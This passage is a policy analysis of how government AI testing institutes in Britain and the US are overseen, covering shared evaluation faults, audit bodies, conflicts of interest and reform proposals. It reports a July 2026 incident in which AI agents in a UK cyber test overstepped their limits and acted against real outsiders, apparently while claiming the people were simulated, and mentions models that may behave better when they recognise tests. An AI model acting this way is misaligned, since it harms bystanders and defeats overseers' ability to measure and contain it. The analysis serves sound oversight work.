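Here p is each evaluator's chance of missing the ability, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12 per cent of the time, three times as often as independent evaluators would. With a correlation of 1, the second evaluator catches nothing that the first missed. These numbers are invented. Nobody has published an estimate of the correlation between real institutes, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero.

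Government testers share a lot of software. CAISI used the UK institute's Inspect to test DeepSeek V4, and the UK, the EU and Australia used CAISI's version of Cybench in the 2025 exercise. Shared software makes differences easier to trace, but it also spreads faults. The wrong file name in the Intercode task would have made the task harder than it should be at every institute that ran it that way, and their matching scores would have made the result look more reliable.

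Shared task sets cause a similar problem. If the answers to a public benchmark were in a model's training data, the developer and the government will get the same inflated score. CAISI's successful check on GPQA-Diamond can't rule this out, which is why its private benchmarks are valuable.

Habits that evaluators share can also affect results. In the 2025 exercise, budgets above 2.5 million tokens brought almost no benefit, but the two models tested were much weaker than those of 2026, which gain a great deal from larger budgets. If every institute kept the old limit, they would agree on scores that were too low. The Network's guidance makes such habits more likely to spread, since it builds on an American document, and NIST said that the February consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts".

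The testers' backgrounds also overlap. UK AISI says it recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its 2024 agreement with the US allows staff exchanges. People trained in the same few laboratories may think of the same attacks and overlook the same ones. Testers with the same access also face the same limits. In the 2024 joint test of o1, both institutes had a snapshot that was bad at using tools, so matching results couldn't have shown what a version with working tool use would do.

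Comparing results during a test can itself make them agree. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to find faults, and it would probably have caught Singapore's arithmetic problem. But evaluators who look for mistakes only when their results differ will gradually remove the disagreements and leave the errors they share. Singapore published its original 89.9 per cent alongside the corrected score, so readers can see how far apart the institutes were before they compared results.

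## Who checks the government testers today?

The British and American governments can check in several ways whether their AI testers spend money properly and follow the rules. Neither government appears to have assigned anyone to regularly check whether the test results are right. That work falls mostly to the testers, the developers whose models they test, and outside researchers, who can see only what the testers publish.

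Checking a test result takes different skills from checking accounts. Suppose a team spends £40,000 testing whether a model can attack a simulated network, and a software fault makes the model fail every time. An auditor can confirm that a manager approved the spending, the suppliers delivered what they charged for, and the staff had security clearance. All of this could be in order even if the team wrongly concluded that the model can't carry out the attack. To find the fault, someone would have to read the transcripts and the code, and perhaps run the test again.

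Such faults happen even in careful exercises. An ordinary audit would have missed the mistake in Singapore's first arithmetic score for Llama 3.1, because nobody had broken a rule or wasted money.

| Check | What it can see | Could it find a wrong score? |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers and departments | Everything the testers know, including secret results | Yes in principle, but they rely on the testers to explain the results |
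| Committees of Parliament and Congress | Witnesses, written answers and any documents they obtain | Rarely, because members can't repeat a test |
| National Audit Office (UK) and Government Accountability Office (US) | Accounts, contracts and internal records | Possibly, with specialist staff and a study designed for the purpose |
| Commerce Department's inspector general (US) | NIST's records and staff | Possibly, though most of the work concerns waste, fraud and misconduct |
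| Information law | Records that no exemption covers | Rarely, because the exemptions cover most of the relevant records |
| Developers | Findings about their own models, and their own scores | Sometimes, but the testers keep their private tasks from them |
| Outside researchers | Published results, methods and software | Sometimes, if they can get both the model and the tasks |

### Parliament, auditors and information law in Britain

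The UK institute is part of a government department, so ministers can ask for its findings, including the secret ones, and have to answer for the institute in Parliament. But few ministers could judge a test themselves. In December 2025 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This gave the institute's findings a direct route to the prime minister, but if he doubted one, he would have had to look beyond his own adviser for a second opinion.

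Parliamentary committees can question the institute's leaders and publish the answers. For example, the director's letter of September 2026 confirmed the Astra test and gave Anthropic's reason for not supplying Mythos 5.1. It also mentioned "daily conversation with industry partners", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The public learned which models the institute had received, but nothing to help them judge whether it had tested them well. A committee could call outside experts to criticise the tests, but those experts would know only what the institute had published.

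The National Audit Office audits the accounts of government departments, studies whether the departments get good value for money, and reports to Parliament. It has a legal right to see the documents it needs. The law stops it from questioning the merits of a policy, but it may examine whether a programme is effective. The office could therefore study whether the institute's tests detect dangerous abilities, if it hired people who could judge the tests. Such studies take months and cover a programme as a whole, so they would be a poor way to catch a mistake in a particular test before the model's release.

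Anyone can request records from the institute's department under the Freedom of Information Act, but the department can refuse if disclosure would harm national security or a company's commercial interests. Information from the intelligence agency GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre, has an even stronger exemption. A request might therefore reveal the institute's spending or conflict-of-interest policy, but probably not the transcripts from a test of an unreleased model.

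### The American centre and the White House

The US centre formally answers to the director of NIST and the commerce secretary. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026). The article cites two former government officials who knew about the conversations, which were still going on, and who spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

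This evidence is fairly thin, since nobody has produced a document or a named witness, and the article gives no example of the White House changing a result. The concern is still reasonable. Critics told the news agency that the centre might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. An informal arrangement would also leave fewer records than a formal one, so an auditor who later suspected interference would have fewer of them to check.

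The centre is poorly placed to resist pressure because it has no permanent head. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director alongside his main job. An acting director with another job has less time to examine a disputed result, and less standing to defend it, than a permanent director.

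The centre is also short of money. It has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies around $80 million a year for the institute. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in the Indian Express in May 2026, puts the British government's backing at £360 million, or about $480 million, without giving the period. That would last six years at $80 million a year. The UK institute has roughly 100 employees, according to the report.

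A small budget makes internal checking harder. The main expense is a second team of specialists with the time to review the first team's work, and an agency with $10 million a year would struggle to keep one. Computation costs much less. Twelve attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra at the Zero Energy range would cost only about $2,000.

The Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt seems to apply to its reports on how particular models performed. As recently as 12 August, the centre and the UK institute had updated their joint assessment of Kimi K3. The centre still issued guidance on incidents in October, and late that month the data company Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre. But guidance and benchmarks can't replace test reports, because researchers need the centre's own results and methods to judge whether it measured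 a model correctly.

Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The news agency mentions no reply, and none appears to have become public. It contrasts this with car safety, where the government runs crash tests and publishes the data. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes a similar comparison with drug approval but is less critical of keeping the framework unpublished, because it treats the tests mainly as early warning for the government. That is a fair defence of keeping some hacking results secret, but it hardly justifies withholding reports on every kind of risk.

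Some people argue that being closer to the White House would make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. Prominence matters, because the government can ignore a well-run test if nobody senior reads the result. The UK institute has had a similar link through Leung. But the centre could send its findings to the White House and still publish them, and Congress could increase its budget without changing whom it reports to. President Trump has also made American dominance in AI a priority, so his staff would have a reason to prefer reassuring results.

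### Congress, auditors and inspectors in the United States

Congressional committees can hold hearings, demand documents and set the centre's budget. On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI", about attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) described what METR, the nonprofit he leads, had learned from incidents across the industry. The hearing shows that Congress is interested in how models behave, but it was not about whether the centre's tests are any good.

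The Government Accountability Office probably comes closest to a body that could check the centre's measurements. It works for Congress rather than the president, has a legal right to federal agencies' records, and employs its own scientists and engineers. It covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026, which showed that it can run simple tests of AI models itself. But it would need much more expertise to review a test on a cyber range, and it usually investigates only when a committee or a law requires it to.

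The Commerce Department's inspector general can audit NIST and investigate its staff. A complaint that an official had suppressed a finding or favoured a contractor would naturally go to that office. The president can remove an inspector general, but must give Congress the reasons 30 days beforehand. The Commerce inspector general has no authority over the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the classified threshold for hacking ability. The NSA has its own inspector general and answers to the intelligence committees in Congress, which do much of their work in secret.

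The Freedom of Information Act exempts classified material, trade secrets and officials' internal deliberations. The White House withheld all 30 records covered by the request for the testing framework, which suggests that the law won't give outsiders much insight into the most sensitive tests.

### What developers and researchers can check

A developer knows how its model normally performs, so it may notice mistakes such as a government team using the wrong settings or a faulty tool. But it has little reason to object when a test makes a dangerous model look weak. Testers also keep their private questions from developers, so a developer may be unable to find out what caused a surprising score.

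Findings about safeguards are easier to verify than findings about ability. If a government team gives a developer a working jailbreak, the developer can confirm it by trying it, but it can't check a report of no weaknesses this way. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release.

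Outside researchers can examine the UK institute's open-source software and repeat some of its tests on public models. CEPA cites an assessment by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, which praised the UK institute's "world-leading work". This praise is useful evidence of the UK institute's reputation, but CEPA does not say whether the assessment re-examined any scores. A Google policy fellow wrote the CEPA article, and the UK institute tests Google's models.

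Even researchers who see a score may not have enough information to judge it. Sayash Kapoor, who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final answer, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can reach the right answer after making a serious mistake that only the transcript would show, and governments rarely publish full transcripts.

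### The UK institute's incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of the UK institute's cyber tests took harmful actions against real people and organisations who had no part in it. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused harm. The episode is the best public example so far of what happens when a government tester makes a serious mistake, because the institute had to investigate its own work while others watched.

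AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. According to AISI, staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. The activity had begun three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring because AISI had nothing designed to watch this kind of test while it was running. AISI also acknowledged that it had allowed open internet access based on a judgement about earlier, weaker models, and had been too slow to reconsider.

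Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the NCSC, made a similar point in a statement on recent incidents in AI tests, writing that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough. The NCSC works closely with the institute, so his comment was a useful check from inside government, though he did not single the institute out.

The institute informed GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and contacted other affected parties before publishing its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. In it, the institute gave the number of runs, named the two models and admitted its mistakes. It deserves credit for this, because outsiders would otherwise have found it hard to piece together what had happened. But the institute itself decided what to investigate and how much of the record to release.

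The account also revealed a problem with the measurement. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. A failure in one of those runs would have been poor evidence that the model lacked the ability. The institute has since added checks that its tasks have correct instructions and a working solution. The public would probably never have heard about the fault if the agents had stayed within bounds.

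By early August, the institute had scanned around 40,000 transcripts from past tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This was sensible, since similar incidents could have gone unnoticed. But the institute did the scan itself, so outsiders can't tell how many cases it might have missed.

### Who reviewed the incident?

The two most detailed reviews came out on 23 October. One, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), is by the institute's own staff, including Xander Davies, who leads its red team. They recreated the original test in simulation and questioned the model about what it was allowed to do. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people involved were simulated, and that other companies' models behaved similarly. They advise testers to treat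 bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model claims to think that nothing is real.

The other is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic counted nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test. Adding the one run involving an OpenAI model gives ten, which matches the institute's total. This supports the institute's count, but it is weaker evidence that the institute found every case, because Anthropic may have been working from the institute's list.

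According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in later tests. Their training may have improved, or they may have realised they were being tested. A developer would naturally prefer to credit its training. If the models had only recognised the test, their better behaviour would be as hard to interpret as Astra's results. The disagreement shows what a second reviewer can add, even one with an interest in the outcome.

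Both reviews are mainly about the model. They don't settle whether the institute's managers assessed the risk properly, why nobody was watching the test, or whether the new protections are good enough. In its post accompanying the staff review, AISI (2026) accepted that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves, and referred readers to its own security update for details.

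In August the institute said it intended to work with METR on a third-party review and was still settling the scope. METR does not appear to have published such a review by early November, and the institute has not said publicly whether it is delayed, confidential or abandoned. For now, almost all the published evidence on the institute's conduct comes from the institute itself.

METR says that independent researchers should lead an investigation of a developer, or at least review it in depth, and that outside experts should be able to run the models and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The institute doesn't hold the training data, so an equally thorough review of its conduct would instead need the full transcripts, the security logs and the risk assessment from before the test.

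On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. The amendments are meant to ensure that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Many details are undecided. It is unclear whether the changes would apply to the institute, which is helping to develop the government's response to such incidents.

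### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cyber agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing. The US centre led the work for NIST. ExecutiveGov reports that the centre drew on its own experience of running secure tests and that members of NIST's consortium gave feedback.

The practices are about "SI control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator has set. The National Law Review explains that these limits can be implicit. The British institute had not specifically told its agents to stay away from outsiders, but they broke a limit that any reasonable operator would have assumed, so the incident appears to meet the definition.

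The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the agencies wrote the practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. Both government testers fit that description. The practices appeared eleven weeks after the British incident, so the institute couldn't have followed them at the time, but they are still a useful standard for judging its response.

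| Practice | UK institute in July and August | UK institute by October |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict agents to a strict list of network destinations | Open internet access was standard in its cyber tests | Open access is no longer standard |
| Monitor agents in real time | General security monitoring only | Live monitoring in place |
| Stop affected agents and pause similar ones | Stopped the runs within an hour, then paused its highest-risk cyber tests | Resumed most testing around the end of September |
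| Check whether similar agents were involved | Reviewed all 122 runs and scanned about 40,000 older transcripts | No full results from the wider search |
| Inform affected parties and the public | Contacted affected parties and published an account after a week | Published updates on 1 and 23 October |
| Use independent external auditors | Planned a review with METR | No published review |

The institute did well at stopping the agents and telling people, and it seems to have fixed the most obvious weaknesses in its monitoring and network access. The main gap is external auditing. The practices call for independent outsiders to assess an organisation's controls, monitoring and incident detection. Such an auditor might have questioned the open internet access before July.

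An outside audit of this kind would show whether testers can contain an agent and notice when it goes too far, but it would not check their scores. A team with excellent security could pass the audit and still test with a token budget so small that every model looked harmless.

The practices also do not specify who would check the American testers. Organisations may voluntarily report details of incidents to the US centre and to a centre at the National Security Agency. If an agent misbehaved in one of the US centre's own tests, the centre would be reporting partly to itself. The US centre has published nothing showing that it has appointed external auditors.

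### Conflicts of interest

The UK institute needs people who understand the most advanced models, and many such people have worked for the companies that build those models. CEPA thinks recruiting leading staff from these companies helped the institute build trust with them. Staff also leave for the industry. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, is now founding an AI company in San Francisco.

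A government tester may go easy on a former colleague or a possible future employer, perhaps without realising it. But moving between a developer and a government testing body doesn't show that anyone has softened a finding, and a ban on hiring from developers would probably make the tests worse. Shares create a more direct conflict, since someone who leaves a developer may keep equity worth far more than a government salary. American law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, and British civil servants have to declare relevant shareholdings. Managers can enforce these rules without knowing anything about AI, but it is much harder to tell whether a tester stopped looking for a weakness too soon.

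The institute depends on developers for access, and this affects the whole institution. In his October speech, Narayan described weeks of talks with the US government and the companies to keep the institute's access to models before release. By then it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An institute that has to negotiate for each new model has a reason to avoid offending the company that owns it, even if nobody makes a threat.

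The institute also does research with companies whose models it tests. UK AISI said its partnership with Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025, includes shared data and joint publications. It also says it started a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers the testing of dangerous abilities and safeguards. These partnerships can give testers information they couldn't get otherwise, but they also make the institute a research partner of companies it is supposed to judge.

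The institute's record is somewhat reassuring. It said Anthropic's model was responsible for most of the actions in the July incident, and it published worrying results about GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after OpenAI launched it. An institute that only wanted to protect its access would probably have said less. But outsiders can't see the findings it decided not to publish, so these cases show only that it is sometimes willing to embarrass a developer.

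The US centre also relies on industry, partly because of its small budget. The chemistry benchmark it developed with Scale AI has 600 questions, and Scale has used it to test about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Meta, which develops advanced models, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in June 2025. Someone with no tie to either company should check the questions before the government relies on the scores, although Meta's stake doesn't make them biased. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money. The centre may well need it, but if its budget depended on lobbying by the companies it tests, it would have another reason to please them.

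Finding a reviewer without such ties is difficult. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK institute, belongs to NIST's consortium and gives technical support to the EU's AI Office. These connections help explain why METR would be a competent reviewer of the July incident, but they also mean that a critical report could damage its relationship with an organisation it works with.

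## What would independent oversight of the testers require?

Independent oversight would need a reviewer who doesn't answer to the testers, can read their transcripts and secret results, and knows enough about AI models to rerun part of the work. Auditors, developers and outside researchers each meet some of these conditions, but no existing body clearly meets them all.

The reviewer's job depends on how a test can go wrong. The table covers five kinds of failure.

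| Failure | Check that would catch it | Access needed | Skill needed | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little effort | Rerun failed tasks with a larger budget and a different scaffold | The tested snapshot with reduced safeguards, and the transcripts | Building AI agents | A second institute or a government research centre |
| Badly chosen threshold | Compare the threshold with evidence about real attacks | The threshold, the reasons for it, and intelligence about attackers | Hacking or biology, and statistics | Specialists with clearance from outside the agency that set it |
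| Scoring error | Mark a sample of attempts again, and run the scoring software on known answers | Transcripts, marking scheme and code | Software testing and knowledge of the subject | A second institute or an accredited laboratory |
| Suppressed result | Match the tests that staff began against the reports they delivered | A full list of tests, draft reports, and messages with officials and developers | Auditing | The National Audit Office, the Government Accountability Office or an inspector general |
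| Unsafe test | Inspect the test environment beforehand and try to break out of it | The environment, its monitoring and the risk assessment | Network security | A national cyber agency or a private security firm |

An auditor could find a suppressed result without knowing much about AI. Too little effort by the testers is probably the most expensive failure to catch, because a reviewer has to build new software and run the model again. The reviewer also needs the same reduced-safeguard version the testers used, because the public product would often refuse to answer.

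Running a test again won't reveal a badly chosen threshold. Suppose an agency treats a model as dangerous only if it can break into at least 15 of 20 simulated networks, but a criminal gang could do serious damage with a model that breaks into five. The agency would then classify some dangerous models as harmless, even if every score were accurate. A reviewer would have to ask why the agency chose 15. The public could see part of the answer. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking benchmarks classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, that tells developers whether to expect a review.

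A reviewer has to check whether a test is safe before it starts. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in National Law Review, explains that the American practices of October 2026 call for a structured risk assessment before each evaluation. Under the practices, organisations should also expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. A reviewer could read the risk assessment and then attack the test environment from inside, as an agent might.

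There is a case for making the reviewer a public body. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, including those for aviation safety and cyber security at nuclear plants. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe and uncertain and the information was sensitive. In the nuclear case, public bodies also audited the auditors. The study did not measure how well these systems work. It estimates that a country like the US would need hundreds of staff to audit the companies developing advanced AI. A team that checked only a sample of the government's tests would need far fewer.

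### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu set out a detailed American plan that covers only the classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. If the director wrongly designates a harmless model, its developer faces a needless delay. If the director fails to designate a dangerous model, it may reach the public without the safeguards it needs. Developers also can't tell whether the NSA treats them all the same, which gives them less reason to volunteer.

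The memo also appears in the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Under Liu's plan, the same agencies would still write the benchmark. The Department of Defense would then assign each model to a federally funded research and development centre, a nonprofit institute that works for the government under a long-term agreement. The developer would give the centre direct access to the model. The centre would test it in a secure environment, keep the full logs and code, and write a classified report rating the model on each standard as "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or "undetermined". The NSA director would make the final decision after receiving this report.

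The "undetermined" category is a good idea because it lets the testers admit that a test was inconclusive. The plan would also leave a written record if the director decided against the evidence. But the research centres would become the testers, and the memo appoints nobody to check them. The agencies would still choose the threshold without outside review, and an official could suppress a classified report from a research centre as easily as one from inside the NSA.

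Liu suggests a budget of $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The centres would start with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year, so each evaluation would cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million at the later budget. The centres would need 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1 per cent of the 6,053 that Congress allows the department for all its centres. Liu calls the staffing estimate very general and hypothetical.

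These sums are small for the Department of Defense but two to five times the US centre's budget. Liu passes over the centre partly because it has too little money and staff to complete so many tests within 30 days. Congress could solve that problem by giving the money to the centre instead. Liu's other reason is that the order keeps authority with national security agencies and the centre isn't one, which is harder to change.

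The memo accepts that an extra assessor takes time but calls the delay manageable, because the research centres already have contracts, secure buildings and trained staff. It doesn't estimate the delay in days, which is a weakness because David Sacks welcomed the 30-day limit by saying that "every day counts", as Federal News Network reported. Sacks also said that the framework was meant for models that are a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not for every new version. If the government keeps to that, the centres may have fewer urgent tests than Liu expects.

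Liu gives two precedents. One is FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, in which accredited assessors examine a service and federal officials decide whether to accept the risk. The other is a defence scheme that checks contractors' cyber security, which one of Liu's proposed research centres helped to design. The Pentagon paused the defence scheme's second phase in July 2026 and in September told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The head of a five-person company said that preparing for and passing an assessment would cost it almost $200,000. AI developers could easily afford that, so the pause mainly shows that a department can drop outside assessment when it becomes unpopular.

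The second half of the proposal is about the "trusted partners" that get early access to a covered model. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing them, after public comment. A partner would have to show that it needs the model to protect critical infrastructure, can keep it secure, will log its use, and will produce a public benefit in proportion to its commercial advantage. A business relationship with the developer wouldn't disqualify a company, but couldn't be the reason for choosing it. Liu puts the cost at $2.5 million, then under $1 million a year.

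A rejected company could base an appeal on these criteria, and they need no secret information. Liu wanted NIST to publish them before the government chose any partners. The White House's list of withheld records shows that officials had begun clearing partners in June. The criteria could therefore now guide only later choices and the periodic reviews that Liu also recommends.

### Are centres that work for the defence department independent enough?

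Liu proposes four research centres whose agreements restrict outside work, so AI developers can't buy their loyalty. But whoever checks a government test must also be independent of the agency that runs it. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, supports all four centres.

The problem is worst at the Center for Communications and Computing, which the Institute for Defense Analyses operates. The NSA sponsors the centre, according to the official list from NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science. The centre does research for the NSA's cyber security and signals intelligence work, as the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Center for Communications and Computing* explains. If its staff thought the NSA director had chosen a bad threshold, they would have to say so to the agency that pays for their work. Two of the others, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute,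 would be better choices. Their primary sponsor is the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, according to the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers*.

A centre's long-term tie to its sponsor is presumed to help it give independent and objective advice, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The tie may have the opposite effect when the advice is about the sponsor. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that each sponsor in the defence department must review its own centre at least every five years. A centre therefore has good reason to keep its sponsor happy. The department's central research office receives these reviews but had no guaranteed access to the centres' annual data.

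Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still improve on the present arrangement. That seems right for technical mistakes, because an engineer at Lincoln Laboratory gains nothing from a wrong score. The argument is less convincing for a bad threshold or a suppressed result, where the sponsor may be at fault.

Departments could instead check each other's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a research centre under the Commerce Department that would study how to measure and evaluate models. Such a laboratory could review the NSA's tests, while a defence centre reviewed those of the US centre at Commerce. This would make each reviewer less dependent on the testers. But both departments answer to the president, so a reviewer would have to work for Congress to be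 protected from the White House.

### Accredited laboratories

Outsiders already check the competence of laboratories that test drinking water or car brakes. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to be impartial, show that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty of its results, and keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the test. An accreditation body sends assessors to read the records and watch the staff at work, then approves the laboratory for particular kinds of test.

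Laboratories also take proficiency tests where suitable ones exist. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and often gives each a z-score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the value the organiser assigns to the sample, and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction requires the laboratory to find out what went wrong. Suppose an organiser had assigned a value of 96 per cent and a spread of 2 points to the arithmetic test that three institutes ran on Llama 3.1 in 2024. The UK's score of 94.8 would have had a satisfactory z-score of −0.6. Singapore's first score of 89.9 would have had a z-score of −3.05, so Singapore would have had to look for the faults that it did in fact find.

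The comparison fails because the organiser of a water test can add a known amount of lead to the sample, whereas nobody knows a model's true ability. Models trained to hide an ability may solve this problem. Researchers have already made such models to compare ways of recovering hidden abilities. An organiser could send one to several institutes without telling them what it can do, and see which of them discover the hidden ability. This would test elicitation directly, without requiring secret information about real models. An institute that passed might still miss a natural ability that is harder to draw out than the planted one.

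Accreditation also suits methods that stay the same for years. A full assessment cycle can take up to five years, and an AI test from five years ago would be useless today. An accreditor could approve how an institute develops and checks its methods, and leave the methods to other reviewers. In the United States, NIST runs one of the country's accreditation programmes and also contains the US centre, so the centre would need a different accreditor.

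Accreditation bodies examine each other, which addresses the common objection that every checker would need another checker. They follow the rules in ISO/IEC 17011, and under international agreements each sends experts to assess the others. No one has to be the final authority, because any member can expose another's mistakes. AI institutes could do something similar, though they share so much software and so many habits that they might all overlook the same fault. Planted faults could also be used to test reviewers. If someone hid a broken tool in one of the tests under review, a reviewer's failure to report it would be evidence that their approval was unreliable.

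### Comparisons between measurement institutes

Like government AI testers, the national measurement institutes that keep each country's standards for mass, time and other quantities are hard to check because nobody in their own country is better at the job. They solve this by comparing themselves with their foreign counterparts. In 1999 they signed an arrangement for doing so, drawn up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory take part.

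In a typical comparison, one institute sends an object such as a metal weight to the others in turn. Each measures it and reports a value with an uncertainty before seeing the other results. The organisers calculate a reference value and publish how far each named institute's result was from it. If the difference is larger than the stated uncertainty allows, the institute has either measured badly or understated its uncertainty. Experts from other institutes also review each institute's claims about what it can measure and how precisely.

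The most valuable practice to copy would be publishing each institute's results separately under its own name, which neither the International Network's 2025 exercise nor the joint assessment of Kimi K3 did. An open-weight model could serve the same purpose as the metal weight, since every institute can hold an identical copy. The unpublished American framework shouldn't prevent this. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

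To compare their skill, institutes would first have to agree on exactly what to measure, for example the highest score reached within 50 million tokens and five working days. A measurement expert would say that the UK and US scores on the 2024 reading test for Llama measured different things, because the institutes gave the model different instructions.

Different people weighing the same object get nearly the same result, but a model's score depends on the tester's prompts, tools and patience. More skilled testers get higher scores, so using the average of all institutes' scores as the reference would mark down the best institute. For tests of dangerous abilities, a better reference would be the highest score that passes a check for cheating. Measurement institutes can also trace the kilogram back to constants of nature, which lets them detect errors they all share. AI testers have nothing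 comparable, except perhaps the models with planted abilities.

### International reviews of regulators

Nuclear and aviation regulators let foreign experts inspect them. A government can invite the International Atomic Energy Agency to review its nuclear regulator. The regulator first assesses itself against the agency's safety standards. A team of senior regulators from other countries then spends about two weeks interviewing staff, reading documents and watching inspections. The team recommends improvements, and a second team visits a few years later to see what has changed. Britain and the United States have hosted these reviews. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well its member states oversee airlines and airports, and publishes the results.

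A similar team visiting an AI institute could ask who may change a report, whether the director has time to do the job, how staff declare their shares in AI companies, and who approves internet access for agents. It would probably have criticised the US centre for having a part-time acting head. The International Network could draw the team from its ten members.

Such a team would be much less likely to find a wrong score. Nuclear reviewers examine how a regulator works and don't redo its calculations for each reactor, so a similar team might praise an AI institute's procedures without noticing that its token budgets were too small. Nuclear reviewers also have detailed international standards to compare a regulator with, while the eight practices the Network agreed on are too general for this. A government might also let foreign visitors see its staffing plans but not its classified hacking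 tests.

Aviation audits have some force because countries care about the consequences. The US aviation authority also assesses countries against the same international standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't start new routes to the United States. An AI institute that got a bad review would lose only some of its reputation, unless developers or other governments stopped relying on its results.

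### Registered plans and sealed records

The easiest reform would be for testers to register their plans with an outside body before they receive the model. Each plan would state the tasks, the token budget, the number of attempts and the result that would count as worrying, so the testers could not redefine "worrying" after seeing the scores. The UK institute already writes most of an evaluation before it gets the model, so registering the plan would add little work.

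The testers could commit to a plan without revealing it by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the document. Changing a single word produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the text. Years later, a reviewer with the original plan could recalculate the hash and confirm that the testers hadn't altered the plan. A public list of hashes, with a code name for each model, would also show how many tests the institute had begun, making it harder to drop an embarrassing one unnoticed.

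A registered plan should leave testers free to follow up surprises, such as an unexpected ability that a model shows on the second day. They could file dated amendments so that a reviewer can see which parts of the test they had planned and which they added later. However, registration won't improve a bad plan unless someone competent reads it before the test.

The testers could also hand over a sealed copy of their transcripts, code and draft reports when they finish. An audit office or archive would keep it and open it on a fixed date, after an incident, or at a reviewer's request. With sealed copies, someone else could have repeated the search of old transcripts that the UK institute did after the July 2026 incident. Transcripts about biological weapons might have to stay closed to the public permanently, but reviewers with clearance could read them.

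Sealed records also help when release schedules are short. A reviewer can check the test plan before the model arrives and spend a day or two on the main findings before launch. If the model is closed, the rest of the review can wait until after launch. Tests of open-weight models should get the fullest review before release, because nobody can recall the model afterwards. Rerunning the tests would also require the developer to keep the tested snapshot available.

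### Cleared reviewers and repeated tests

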